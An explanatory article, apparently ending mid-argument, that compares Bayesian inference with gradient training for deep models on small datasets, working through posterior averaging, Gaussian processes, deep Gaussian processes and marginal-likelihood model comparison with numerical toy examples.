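# Bayesian inference and gradient training for deep models when data is scarce

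## What separates gradient training from Bayesian inference in a deep model?

Gradient training fits a model to data by searching for one good setting of the model's parameters, and it predicts with that setting alone. Bayesian inference weights every possible setting by how well it accounts for the data and how plausible it was beforehand, then averages their predictions using those weights. Almost all deep learning uses gradient training, usually on large datasets. In fields such as healthcare, however, each example can be expensive to collect, and the question there is whether Bayesian inference is worth the extra computation.

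### One setting of the parameters

A deep model is a chain of functions. The input goes into the first function, the output of the first goes into the second, and so on until the last one returns a prediction. In a neural network, the most common deep model, each link multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds a further list of numbers (the biases) and puts the result through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, writes the chain in three lines:

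h₀ = x

hᵢ = Aᵢ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

y = hₙ

Here x is the input, y the prediction, Wᵢ and bᵢ the weights and biases of layer i, and Aᵢ its nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the model's depth is the number of hidden layers. The parameters, w, are all the weights and biases together. Even a network that reads a 16-by-16-pixel image, has one hidden layer of 100 units and returns a score for each of three classes has 26,003 parameters.

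Fitting requires a measure of how well a parameter setting accounts for the data. The usual measure is the likelihood, p(D | w), the probability that the model with parameters w gives to the outputs in the dataset D. For independent examples, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual outputs, so its negative logarithm is a sum of penalties, one per example. If the outputs equal the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise, the penalty is the familiar squared error. For classification, it is the equally familiar cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class.

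Gradient training starts from random weights and repeats one small step:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

L is the loss, the average penalty over the training data. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step size η sets how far the parameters move in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The exact gradient is slow to compute on a large dataset, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples, drawing a new batch for each step.

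After thousands of such steps, the procedure stops at a single parameter setting ŵ, which statisticians call a point estimate. A network with this one setting can still return probabilities, such as a 90% chance that an image shows a six. But that figure reflects only the noise in the data as ŵ describes it. It ignores the possibility that another setting, which fits the training examples equally well, might give a 20% chance. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about the parameters (epistemic uncertainty), which shrinks with more data, from noise in the observations (aleatoric uncertainty), which does not.

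### All settings at once

Bayesian inference treats the parameters themselves as uncertain. It begins with a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the parameters before any data comes in. For neural networks the default is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight, which makes moderate weights likely and very large ones unlikely. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after seeing the data:

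p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

A setting of the weights w gets a high posterior probability if it is plausible under the prior and makes the observed data likely. The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), is the marginal likelihood, which is the average of the likelihood over the prior. It is the same for every w, so it doesn't affect how settings rank, but Bayesians use it to compare architectures.

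To predict the output y for a new input x, the Bayesian asks every setting for its prediction and averages the answers, with the posterior as the weights. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

As a toy example, suppose only three settings are possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a new image, their predicted probabilities of a six are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Using only the most probable setting gives 0.9. Averaging all three by posterior probability gives 0.61, because half of the posterior probability lies with settings under which the image is probably not a six.

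Ordinary training fits into the same formula. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes it as Bayesian inference with a very crude posterior that puts all its probability on the single point ŵ. How much the point estimate's predictions differ from the Bayesian average depends on the shape of the true posterior. The two nearly coincide if the posterior has one narrow peak and the predictions hardly vary across it, but they can differ a good deal if many different weight settings remain plausible.

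A prior alone does not make a method Bayesian in this sense. Many practitioners use weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. Minimising that loss gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. As Arbel and colleagues stress, the MAP estimate is still a single point. The prior affects where that point lies, but the method does not average over other possible weights.

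For a given w, the numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to compute by running the network on the data and multiplying the likelihood by the prior, but averaging requires integrals over all w. For the small network above, a grid with just ten values per parameter would have 10^26003 points. Drawing settings at random from the prior is hardly better, since almost none of them fit the data and the few that do carry nearly all the weight. The integrals can't be solved algebraically either, because the parameters pass through one nonlinear function after another, and the resulting posterior has many separate peaks and no formula for its integral. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) likewise cites both high dimensionality and nonlinearity as reasons why exact computation is generally infeasible.

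A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights have a prior and a posterior instead of one trained value. In practice, the posterior always has to be approximated. One family of methods replaces it with a simpler distribution whose averages are easy to compute. Another draws a finite number of weight settings from the posterior, or from something close to it, and averages their predictions. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as the gradient training that precedes it, but they report that it is typically used on networks with millions of parameters, far fewer than the largest networks have. A Bayesian network's experimental results depend on both the model and the approximation, and it can be hard to tell which is responsible for a good or bad result.

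A much simpler method is the deep ensemble, which trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages the predictions. It needs no prior or sampler, but its memory use grows in proportion to the number of networks. Wilson and Izmailov consider it a good way of carrying out the Bayesian average. Sommer and Rügamer regard it as a strong baseline, but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Both descriptions can hold, since averaging a few good and varied networks may work well even if the networks aren't distributed according to the posterior.

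### What makes data scarce

Generalisation is the ability of a fitted model to predict well on data it was not fitted to. The standard way to measure it is to set some examples aside as a test set. A model that does well on its training examples but poorly on the test set has overfitted, meaning it has learned chance features of the sample along with the underlying pattern.

A finite dataset alone can't determine what to predict for new inputs, because infinitely many rules fit the data but give different predictions elsewhere. The choice among them depends on the assumptions that come with the model, called its inductive bias. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that has seen only a few pictures and relies on the backgrounds. A person can learn from a dozen pictures because they already know that a picture has an object and a background, and that the object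 is what matters.

So no fixed number of examples counts as scarce for every model. Ten points are ample for fitting a straight line, but too few for a polynomial with powers of x up to the 15th without further assumptions, because it has 16 coefficients and infinitely many such curves run exactly through all ten points. The polynomial becomes usable with a suitable preference for some of these curves over others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of x, so that the fit uses high powers only where they are needed to match the data. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both a plain 15th-order polynomial and a plain quadratic at every training set size tested. These are simple curves, and finding an equally suitable preference for a network with thousands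 of weights is harder, since a single weight has no meaning on which to base one.

The same dependence appears in image recognition at a far larger scale. Convolutional networks have a strong built-in assumption that a small patch of an image means the same thing wherever it appears, and they do well on comparatively small datasets. Vision transformers assume less. They overtook convolutional networks on some tasks with the help of a dataset of 300 million images, far more than the 1.2 million in ImageNet, a standard benchmark.

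Even a very large dataset can contain little information about some of a model's parameters. *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) distinguishes "tall" data, which has many examples for a small, fixed number of parameters, from "wide" data, where there are many parameters or their number grows with the examples. For example, a shop with a billion sales records still has only a few about a customer who joined yesterday. The posterior shrinks towards a point with tall data, which weakens the case for averaging over parameters, but with wide data it may stay broad however many records arrive.

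Counting a model's parameters doesn't replace examining its assumptions, because some models with infinitely many parameters still give smooth, simple predictions from a handful of data points.

### Gaussian processes and the claim of 2013

The best-known model of that kind is the Gaussian process. It can be pictured as thousands of smooth random curves. Adding three data points rules out every curve that misses any of them. The remaining curves lie close together near the points and spread out in the gaps and beyond the ends. Their average is the prediction, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The original curves represent the prior and the remaining curves represent the posterior, so this is the same Bayesian inference as before, but with distributions over functions instead of weights.

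A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With one common kernel, the correlation falls as the inputs get farther apart, and a number called the length-scale controls how quickly it falls. Shorter length-scales give wigglier curves.

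Unlike a neural network, a Gaussian process doesn't require drawing sample curves and discarding those that don't fit the data. When the noise is Gaussian too, exact formulas give the average and spread of the curves that remain. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* works through the smallest case, with one observation and no noise. Before any data, every function value has mean 0 and variance 1, and the values at two inputs have covariance 0.9. If the first value is observed to be 1.2, the prediction for the second is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of about 0.44. With a covariance of 0.95, the prediction rises to 1.14 and the standard deviation drops to about 0.31. For n observations, the same calculation uses an n by n matrix, and the work grows with the cube of n, which is a serious burden for a million examples but not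 for 150.

Gaussian processes and neural networks are more closely related than they look. Neil Lawrence's teaching notes, *Gaussian Processes*, describe a result from Radford Neal's 1994 thesis on Bayesian neural networks: a one-layer network with suitably scaled random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Such a process lacks depth. Feeding the output of one Gaussian process into another adds depth and gives a deep Gaussian process, but the exact formulas no longer apply, so approximation is needed again.

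When Damianou and Lawrence published *Deep Gaussian Processes* in 2013, most deep models were stacks of simple networks with binary hidden units, and researchers typically trained them by SGD on relatively large datasets. Damianou and Lawrence claimed that their fully Bayesian treatment allows the use of deep models even when data is scarce. They also claimed that a computable lower bound on the marginal likelihood offers a principled way to choose the number of layers and the size of each. In their experiment on 150 images of digits, the bound favoured the deepest model they tried, which had five layers.

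Bayesian inference averages over the parameter settings that fit the data, which should predict better from few examples than using a single setting. It should also produce a score that ranks architectures without a separate test set.

Good prediction from little data and a correct ranking of models can each occur without the other. A deep ensemble may predict very well from little data, yet it produces no marginal likelihood for comparing models. In a deep Gaussian process, the lower bound on the marginal likelihood might be close to the true value for a shallow model and far below it for a deep one, and the ranking would then be wrong even if both models predicted well. A correct ranking only orders the candidates, so the best of five deep Gaussian processes can still predict worse than a network trained by gradient descent.

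## Why should averaging over parameters matter most with few examples?

Small datasets leave more parameter settings plausible, so averaging over those settings should matter most when data is scarce. For a straight line with one unknown slope, we can calculate the full effect with simple arithmetic.

### One observation and a hundred

Suppose y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the slope w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The only observation is y = 2 at x = 1, and the task is to predict y at x = 3.

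A line with slope 2 passes through the observation, so the best fit is w = 2. It predicts 3 × 2 = 6, with variance 1 from the noise.

The Bayesian calculation uses the precision, which is one divided by the variance. Precisions add, so the prior's precision of 1 and the observation's precision of 1 give the posterior for w a precision of 2 and a variance of 0.5. Its mean is 1, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the observed slope of 2, because the prior and the observation have equal precision. At x = 3 the prediction therefore has mean 3 and variance 3² × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. Uncertainty about the slope contributes 4.5 of that variance, and noise contributes 1. The 95% interval for y is 4.0 to 8.0 using the best fit and −1.6 to 7.6 using the Bayesian calculation.

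Now suppose there are 100 observations at x = 1, and they average 2. The posterior precision rises to 101 and the mean slope to 200/101, or about 1.98. The Bayesian prediction at x = 3 has mean 5.94 and variance 9/101 + 1, or about 1.09. The best fit still predicts 6 with variance 1, so the two methods nearly agree. The standard deviation of the slope was 1 under the prior, 0.71 after one observation and 0.10 after a hundred. Statisticians call this narrowing of the posterior around one setting posterior concentration.

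Part of the difference after one observation comes from the prior, not from averaging. The MAP estimate, w = 1, predicts 3 with variance 1, so the prior alone moves the prediction from 6 to 3. Averaging then adds the extra variance. This extra variance is x²/2, which is zero at x = 0 and 4.5 at x = 3, so raising the fitted line's noise variance by a constant would not have the same effect. In a neural network, averaging usually moves the mean prediction as well, because the output is not a linear function of the weights.

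### The lowest expected log loss

A wider interval is not necessarily better, so comparing the two predictions requires a score. The usual choice is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The Bayesian prediction has the lowest expected log loss if the tasks really come from the prior. To set this up, draw w from the prior, draw a dataset D using that w, and draw a new output y at an input x chosen without knowledge of w. The predictor knows x and D but not w. Given D, the possible values of w follow the posterior, so y follows the posterior predictive distribution p(y | x, D). Write p for this distribution and q for the prediction of any rival method. The expected log loss of q is

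−∫ p log q dy = −∫ p log p dy + ∫ p log(p/q) dy

The first term on the right is the expected loss of p itself. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow p. It is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive number t:

−KL(p‖q) = ∫ p log(q/p) dy ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) dy = ∫ q dy − ∫ p dy = 0

Equality holds only when q = p. Since the inequality holds for each dataset, it also holds on average over datasets. Any other predictor's excess loss is then its expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive distribution.

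In the example with one observation, the best fit has an excess of 5.90 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and the MAP estimate has 1.40. After 100 observations, the best fit's excess is only 0.004 nats.

The proof averages over tasks from the prior, so it gives no guarantee for a single real dataset. If the true slope in the example is 2, the best fit is exactly right at x = 3, and the Bayesian prediction is 1.26 nats worse. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues prove the result for an arbitrary distribution of tasks. If real tasks follow a different distribution from the assumed prior, the best predictor is the posterior predictive distribution that uses the real distribution as its prior.

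How much a mismatch costs is easy to work out for the line. Fix the true slope, let only the noise in the single observation vary, and compare each prediction at x = 3 with that of someone who knows the slope. The average excess log loss, in nats, is:

| True slope | Best fit | Bayesian, N(0,1) prior | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 5.76 | 1.15 |

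With the N(0,1) prior, the Bayesian prediction beats the best fit for any slope between about −4.3 and 4.3. Only about one in 70,000 slopes drawn from that prior falls outside this range, but a real problem may well have a slope of 5 if someone chose the prior carelessly.

The last column uses a flat prior, which favours no slope over any other. After the observation y = 2, its prediction has mean 6 and variance 10. The best fit has the same mean, so the two differ only through averaging, and the flat-prior prediction still does better at every true slope. This is a case of a theorem that Aitchison published in 1975. For Gaussian data with known variance, the flat-prior Bayesian prediction has lower expected KL loss than the best fit whatever the true mean, as Brown, George and Xu (2008) recount in *Admissible predictive density estimation*. They also prove that a method in this problem must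 be Bayesian under some prior if no other method does at least as well at every true mean and better at some. Aitchison's guarantee holds at every true mean, so it is stronger than one that holds only on average over the prior, but it covers only a simple family of models. A neural network has no equally obvious flat prior over functions.

### When more data closes the gap

For the line, the advantage of averaging shrinks quickly as n grows. With n observations at x = 1, the best fit has an average excess of 9/(2n) at x = 3, and the flat-prior Bayesian prediction has ½ log(1 + 9/n). These are 4.50 and 1.15 for one observation, 0.45 and 0.32 for ten, and 0.045 and 0.043 for a hundred. Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*, derives the same pattern for a broad class of well-behaved models with p parameters. Both predictions have an expected KL loss of p/(2n) to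 leading order and differ only in terms of order 1/n². The derivation holds p fixed while n grows, so it doesn't describe a network with more parameters than examples.

Posterior concentration also requires that the data determine every parameter. Suppose that y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and each weight has an independent N(0,1) prior, and that x₁ = x₂ = 1 in every training example. The data then determine only the sum of the weights. If the outputs average 2 over a huge number of examples, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit equally well, but at the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 they predict 1, 2 and 5. The solution that gradient training reaches depends on where it starts. From (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1), and from (1, −1) it reaches (2, 0). The Bayesian prediction at the new input has mean 1 and variance 1.5, and more examples of the same kind will not reduce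 that variance to the noise variance. The same problem arises in classifying photographs of cats and dogs if the two animals always appear against different backgrounds.

Neural networks have a lot of this freedom, particularly on small datasets. The small network with 26,003 parameters would have over 170 parameters for each example in a dataset of 150 images. Wilson and Izmailov base their argument for Bayesian deep learning on this freedom. They argue that the data usually don't single out one parameter setting, and that the settings that fit produce many functions that perform well but disagree on new inputs.

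Averaging over parameter settings helps only when the settings compute different functions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a new setting that computes the same function, so averaging the two gains nothing. Wilson and Izmailov therefore care more about finding functions that differ than about covering the whole posterior. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression problem whose data come in separate clusters. A reference prediction from 200 sampling runs was uncertain between the clusters, and so was an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. A simpler approximation that covered only one region of similar solutions was far too confident there.

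Disagreement also determines how much an average gains over its members. Hülskamp and colleagues use a classical identity showing that, for any true distribution of outcomes, the average log loss of several predictors equals the log loss of their averaged prediction plus a gain, which is zero only if all of them agree. In the earlier toy example, three settings gave an image a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of showing a six, and their weighted average was 61%. If the image is a six, the average has a log loss of 0.49, against a weighted mean of 0.65 for the three settings. If it isn't, the figures are 0.94 and 1.35. The most probable setting alone would have a loss of 0.11 if the image is a six and 2.30 if it isn't. Averaging can therefore do worse than the best single setting, but nobody knows beforehand which setting that is. Unlike the optimality proof, this identity doesn't require the task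 to come from the prior.

Averaging over parameters may keep an advantage even in large samples, according to singular learning theory, which studies models where different parameter settings can give the same predictions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory to neural networks. The expected KL loss of the exact Bayesian prediction is about λ/n, where λ acts as half the effective number of parameters. For a maximum likelihood or MAP estimate it is about C/n, with a different constant C for each. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ and C both equal d/2, as in Aslan's result. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2, and C is generally larger than λ. Both losses still go to zero as the data grows, but the point estimate's loss stays larger by a roughly constant factor.

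These formulas are a weaker guide to 150 images than they may seem, because they hold in the limit of many examples, for an exact posterior, and assuming the network can represent the true function. Murfet and colleagues point out that an approximate posterior may have a different constant. They tested small networks on simulated data, sampling only the weights of the last one or two layers and leaving the rest at their MAP values. Even this partial averaging improved on the MAP estimate. But a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior near its peak with a Gaussian, did at least ten times worse than the other approximations when they applied it to the last two layers, where the model is singular. In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi noted in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the theoretical support for λ was still limited to Bayesian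 inference. They proved that a local version of λ also limits two general measures of a model's complexity, which partly explains why it had tracked test error in gradient-trained networks.

### Does the prior favour functions that generalise?

All of this depends on the posterior giving enough weight to good functions. In a 2020 blog post, the machine learning researchers Gelada and Buckman argued that the posterior of a Bayesian neural network may not do this. Suppose one function predicts correctly everywhere, and another fits the training data equally well but is wrong on new inputs. Functions of the second kind exist because a network can fit the correct training labels together with deliberately wrong labels for other inputs. Both functions give the training data the same likelihood, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the posterior as in the prior. If they were about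 equally probable under the prior, they remain so after training data is taken into account.

As an extreme case, suppose there are 20 possible inputs, each with a yes or no label, and the prior gives equal probability to all 2²⁰ ways of labelling them. After 19 labels, two labellings remain, one with a yes for the last input and one with a no. The Bayesian prediction for that input is still 50%, because this prior treats each label as an independent coin toss and the other 19 labels therefore carry no information about it. That prediction still has the lowest expected log loss under this prior.

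Gelada and Buckman suspected that the usual Gaussian prior on the weights gives roughly similar probability to solutions that generalise well and those that generalise badly. Their reasoning was that the prior gives similar probability to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong. They called this part of their argument speculation. They accepted that Bayesian networks generalise in practice, but suggested that this might be due to the approximations used, which could be far from the true posterior.

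In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) agrees that the prior over functions matters, but replies that a vague prior over weights does not make the prior over functions vague. The architecture turns random weights into structured functions. For example, a convolutional network with random weights already treats shifted copies of an image patch alike. The suspicion about nearby weights is also incomplete, because a function's prior probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce it. Two equally probable settings can therefore belong to functions with very different prior probabilities, if one function fills a large region of weight space and the other a tiny one.

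Wilson and Izmailov looked for such structure in an untrained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, by drawing its weights at random and giving it images of handwritten digits. Its outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. They also fitted a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With random labels, it fitted every training example but scored 10.4% on the test set, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same model scored 54.3%. A model can therefore be flexible enough to fit random labels and still favour sensible functions. In a two-class version of the task, the approximate marginal likelihood fell as they corrupted more of the labels, which means that the prior made the wrong labels less probable than the right ones.

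Experiments that compare the posterior over functions with the results of training give more direct evidence. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) estimated how often SGD finds a particular function that fits the training set, and the function's Bayesian probability, which is its probability when the weights are random but must fit the same data. The two correlated closely across a range of architectures and datasets, and the Bayesian probability was much higher for simple functions with low test error. An earlier experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found similar agreement for a small network learning functions with yes-or-no inputs. Both studies estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, so their results depend on that approximation. But according to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics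 of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Chiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks found by drawing random weights, without using gradients, can also generalise.

*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that the exact posterior over functions approaches that of a Gaussian process as the layers become very wide. With a suitable kernel, a Gaussian process learns about new inputs from nearby observations. This is a theoretical argument against the idea that Bayesian networks work only because of the approximations. But the proof concerns the limit of infinite width and doesn't show how close a particular narrow network comes to it.

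None of these answers makes the default prior right for every problem. Convolutional networks suit photographs and digits because people designed them for images. *Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes that each architecture favours functions of a certain complexity, even with random weights, and generalises when the target function has similar complexity. An architecture that favours simple functions would then be a poor choice for a complicated target, and a few examples would do little to correct that preference.

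Mingard's result also weakens the case for Bayesian inference in one respect. If SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, ordinary training already benefits from the prior's preference for simple functions. The remaining advantage of Bayesian prediction then comes from averaging over functions that fit the data but disagree about the new input.

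## How does the marginal likelihood compare architectures, and why can a point estimate not?

We can average over a model's parameters only after choosing the model. For a deep model, that means choosing the number of layers and the size of each, and Damianou and Lawrence proposed doing this with a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. A coin with an unknown bias is a simple example, with only one parameter, that shows how the marginal likelihood can be used to rank models and why the best fit alone can't.

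### The probability of the data under a model

Written out for a particular model M, the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, is

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

The marginal likelihood of a model M is the probability of producing exactly the dataset D by drawing parameters at random from the prior and then generating outputs with them. The prior is part of M, so two networks with the same layers but different priors count as different models.

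Bayes' rule works for models as it does for parameters:

p(M₁ | D) / p(M₂ | D) = [p(D | M₁) / p(D | M₂)] × [p(M₁) / p(M₂)]

Statisticians call the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods the Bayes factor. If the models were equally plausible beforehand, it gives the odds between them given the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) traces the approach to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys began publishing in 1919.

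Suppose ten tosses of a coin give 6 heads and 4 tails in a particular order. One model holds that the coin is fair, so the sequence has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.00098. The other model gives the coin an unknown probability of heads, θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. For a given θ, the likelihood is θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴. It is highest at θ = 0.6, where it reaches 0.00119. Averaged over the prior, it is

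∫ θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ dθ = 6! 4! / 11! = 1/2310 ≈ 0.00043

The flexible model fits better at its best setting, but the marginal likelihood favours the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1 (2310 to 1024).

This is because each model has a total probability of 1 to divide among the 1,024 possible sequences. Under the flexible model's uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so six heads has probability 1/11, or 0.09. Under the fair-coin model, six heads has probability 210/1024, or 0.21, because very lopsided results are rare. If the tosses had given 9 heads and 1 tail, the marginal likelihood would have favoured the flexible model by 9.3 to 1. It therefore favours a simple model only when a more flexible one isn't needed to explain the data.

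Odds of 2.3 to 1 are weak evidence. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, the fair coin is now 69% probable. A full Bayesian prediction would average over both models. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.50 under the fair coin and 0.58 under the flexible model, which gives a weighted average of 0.53. Using only the most probable model is a reasonable shortcut if that model has nearly all the probability.

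A model invented after seeing the data can have a very high marginal likelihood. David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) discusses the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the dataset that occurred. For ten coin flips, its marginal likelihood is 1, which is 1,024 times that of the fair coin. But there is one such hypothesis for each of the 1,024 possible sequences, and if they share their prior probability equally, the whole class gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/1,024, the same as the fair coin.

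### Fit times Occam factor

If the posterior has one clear peak, the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes this for one parameter with a uniform prior as

p(D | M) ≈ p(D | ŵ, M) × σ_post / σ_prior

Here ŵ is the best-fitting setting, and σ_post and σ_prior are the widths of the posterior and the prior. The ratio σ_post/σ_prior is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For the coin, the prior allowed the whole range from 0 to 1, and the data narrowed this to an effective width of 0.36, so the Occam factor is 0.36. Multiplying it by the best-fit likelihood of 0.00119 gives the marginal likelihood of 0.00043.

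With several parameters, the Occam factor is a ratio of volumes instead of widths. If the data narrow each of ten parameters independently to a tenth of its prior range, the factor is 10⁻¹⁰, so adding those parameters raises the marginal likelihood only if they improve the best-fit likelihood more than ten-billionfold. A parameter whose uncertainty the data don't change contributes a factor of 1, so it incurs no penalty.

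MacKay applies the idea to the number sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One rule is to add 4 each time. Another is to replace x by −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which gives the same four numbers and then −19.9. Both rules fit perfectly, so goodness of fit can't distinguish them. MacKay's prior for the adding rule allows whole numbers from −50 to 50 for the starting value and for the step. Only one of these 101² combinations gives the sequence, so the rule's marginal likelihood is about 0.0001. The cubic rule needs a starting value and three fractions, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50, and its marginal likelihood is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If the two rules have equal prior probability, the adding rule is about forty million times more probable given the sequence. The exact figure depends on the ranges MacKay chose.

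### What the peak leaves out

Comparing models by their best fit can't penalise flexibility, because a flexible model usually contains the simpler one as a special case. The fair coin is the flexible model with θ fixed at 0.5, so letting θ vary can't lower the maximum likelihood. Likewise, a network with extra hidden units reproduces the smaller network when those units' outgoing weights are zero. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that maximum likelihood never gives a reason to impose a constraint.

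If we refit θ to each of the 1,024 sequences and add up the best-fit likelihoods, the total is 4.66. The fair coin's likelihoods add up to 1, as they must for a probability distribution. The flexible model's best-fit score is therefore not a probability that the model assigned to the data in advance, so comparing it with the fair coin's score isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

Using the MAP estimate doesn't solve this. Its score is the likelihood times the prior density at the peak, and a density depends on the units of the parameter. With θ between 0 and 1, the uniform prior has density 1, and the flexible model scores 0.00119 against the fair coin's 0.00098. If θ is a percentage instead, the same prior has density 0.01. The flexible model's score drops to 0.0000119, and the fair coin scores 82 times higher, although nothing about the coin or anyone's beliefs has changed. The peak's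 width grows by the same factor of 100, from 0.36 to 36, so the marginal likelihood, height times width, is still 0.00043. The location of the peak can also change. If log-odds replace θ as the parameter, the peak moves from θ = 0.60 to θ = 0.58.

A high peak may also contain little probability if it is narrow. Suppose one model reaches a likelihood of 0.01, but only over a thousandth of its prior range, while another reaches 0.002 over a tenth of its range. The peaks contribute 0.00001 and 0.0002 to the marginal likelihoods, so the second model is favored by 20 to 1 even though its best fit is worse. A point estimate doesn't include these widths, but Laplace and variational methods add an estimate of the volume.

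The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a correction that takes less computation. It subtracts (k/2) log n from the best-fit log likelihood, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. For the coin it gives odds of 2.6 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, close to the exact 2.3. But BIC relies on having far more observations than parameters, and it penalises every parameter equally, whatever the prior.

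### One prediction at a time

The rules of probability also allow the marginal likelihood to be written as a product of predictions, or in logarithms as a sum:

log p(D | M) = log p(y₁ | M) + log p(y₂ | y₁, M) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

Each term is the log probability of the next observation under the posterior predictive distribution, given only the observations before it.

For the flexible coin model, the probability of heads after h heads and t tails is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). If the tosses come in the order H T H H T H T H H T, the model gives the observed outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 3/5, 2/6, 4/7, 3/8, 5/9, 6/10 and 4/11. Their product is 1/2310, as before. Any other order of 6 heads and 4 tails changes the individual predictions but gives the same product. The fair-coin model gives every outcome a probability of 1/2. The flexible model's product is lower because it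 gives some outcomes low probabilities, such as 1/3 for tails on the second toss, while it learns a bias that turns out to be small.

The marginal likelihood therefore never scores an observation with a posterior already conditioned on it, so the training data can also serve as a test.

The calculation fails if we replace the posterior with a point estimate at each step. After one head, the best-fitting θ is 1, so tails has probability zero on the second toss. The first tail would then make the whole product zero, however well the model predicted the other tosses.

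### Holding data out

Researchers who use gradient training usually compare architectures on a held-out validation set. When data is scarce, this takes examples away from training, and the validation set is still too small for a precise comparison. If 30 of 150 examples are held out, only 120 remain for training. If a network classifies 80% of those 30 correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 percentage points. Another network that gets two more examples right scores 87%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

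In practice the errors can be larger still. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) examines a public contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans of 144 people, with 86 used for training, 30 for a public test and 28 for a private one. Differences between the two test scores implied error bounds of around ±15 points. Picking the best of many noisy scores increases the error. Varoquaux also ran nearly 50 analysis methods on scans with labels altered so that the expected accuracy was 50%. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 scanning sessions, but went up to 71% with only four. A researcher who chose the top method would then have reported 71% accuracy when the expected accuracy was 50%.

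Cross-validation makes better use of the data. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the examples into k parts, trains k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the k test scores. Each example is used for both training and testing, but never in the same run. The result is still noisy. For 100 examples, Varoquaux gives error bounds of about ±10 points, compared with ±7 for an ideal test on 100 independent examples. The spread of scores across the parts understates this error because the training sets overlap. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of a study that compared deep learning with other methods for predicting bioactivity, likewise found in simulations that error bars based on this spread are often too narrow.

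The marginal likelihood turns out to be a very thorough form of cross-validation. Let S(p) be the average log probability per held-out example, taken over every way of holding out p of the n examples and predicting them from the rest. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that

log p(D | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

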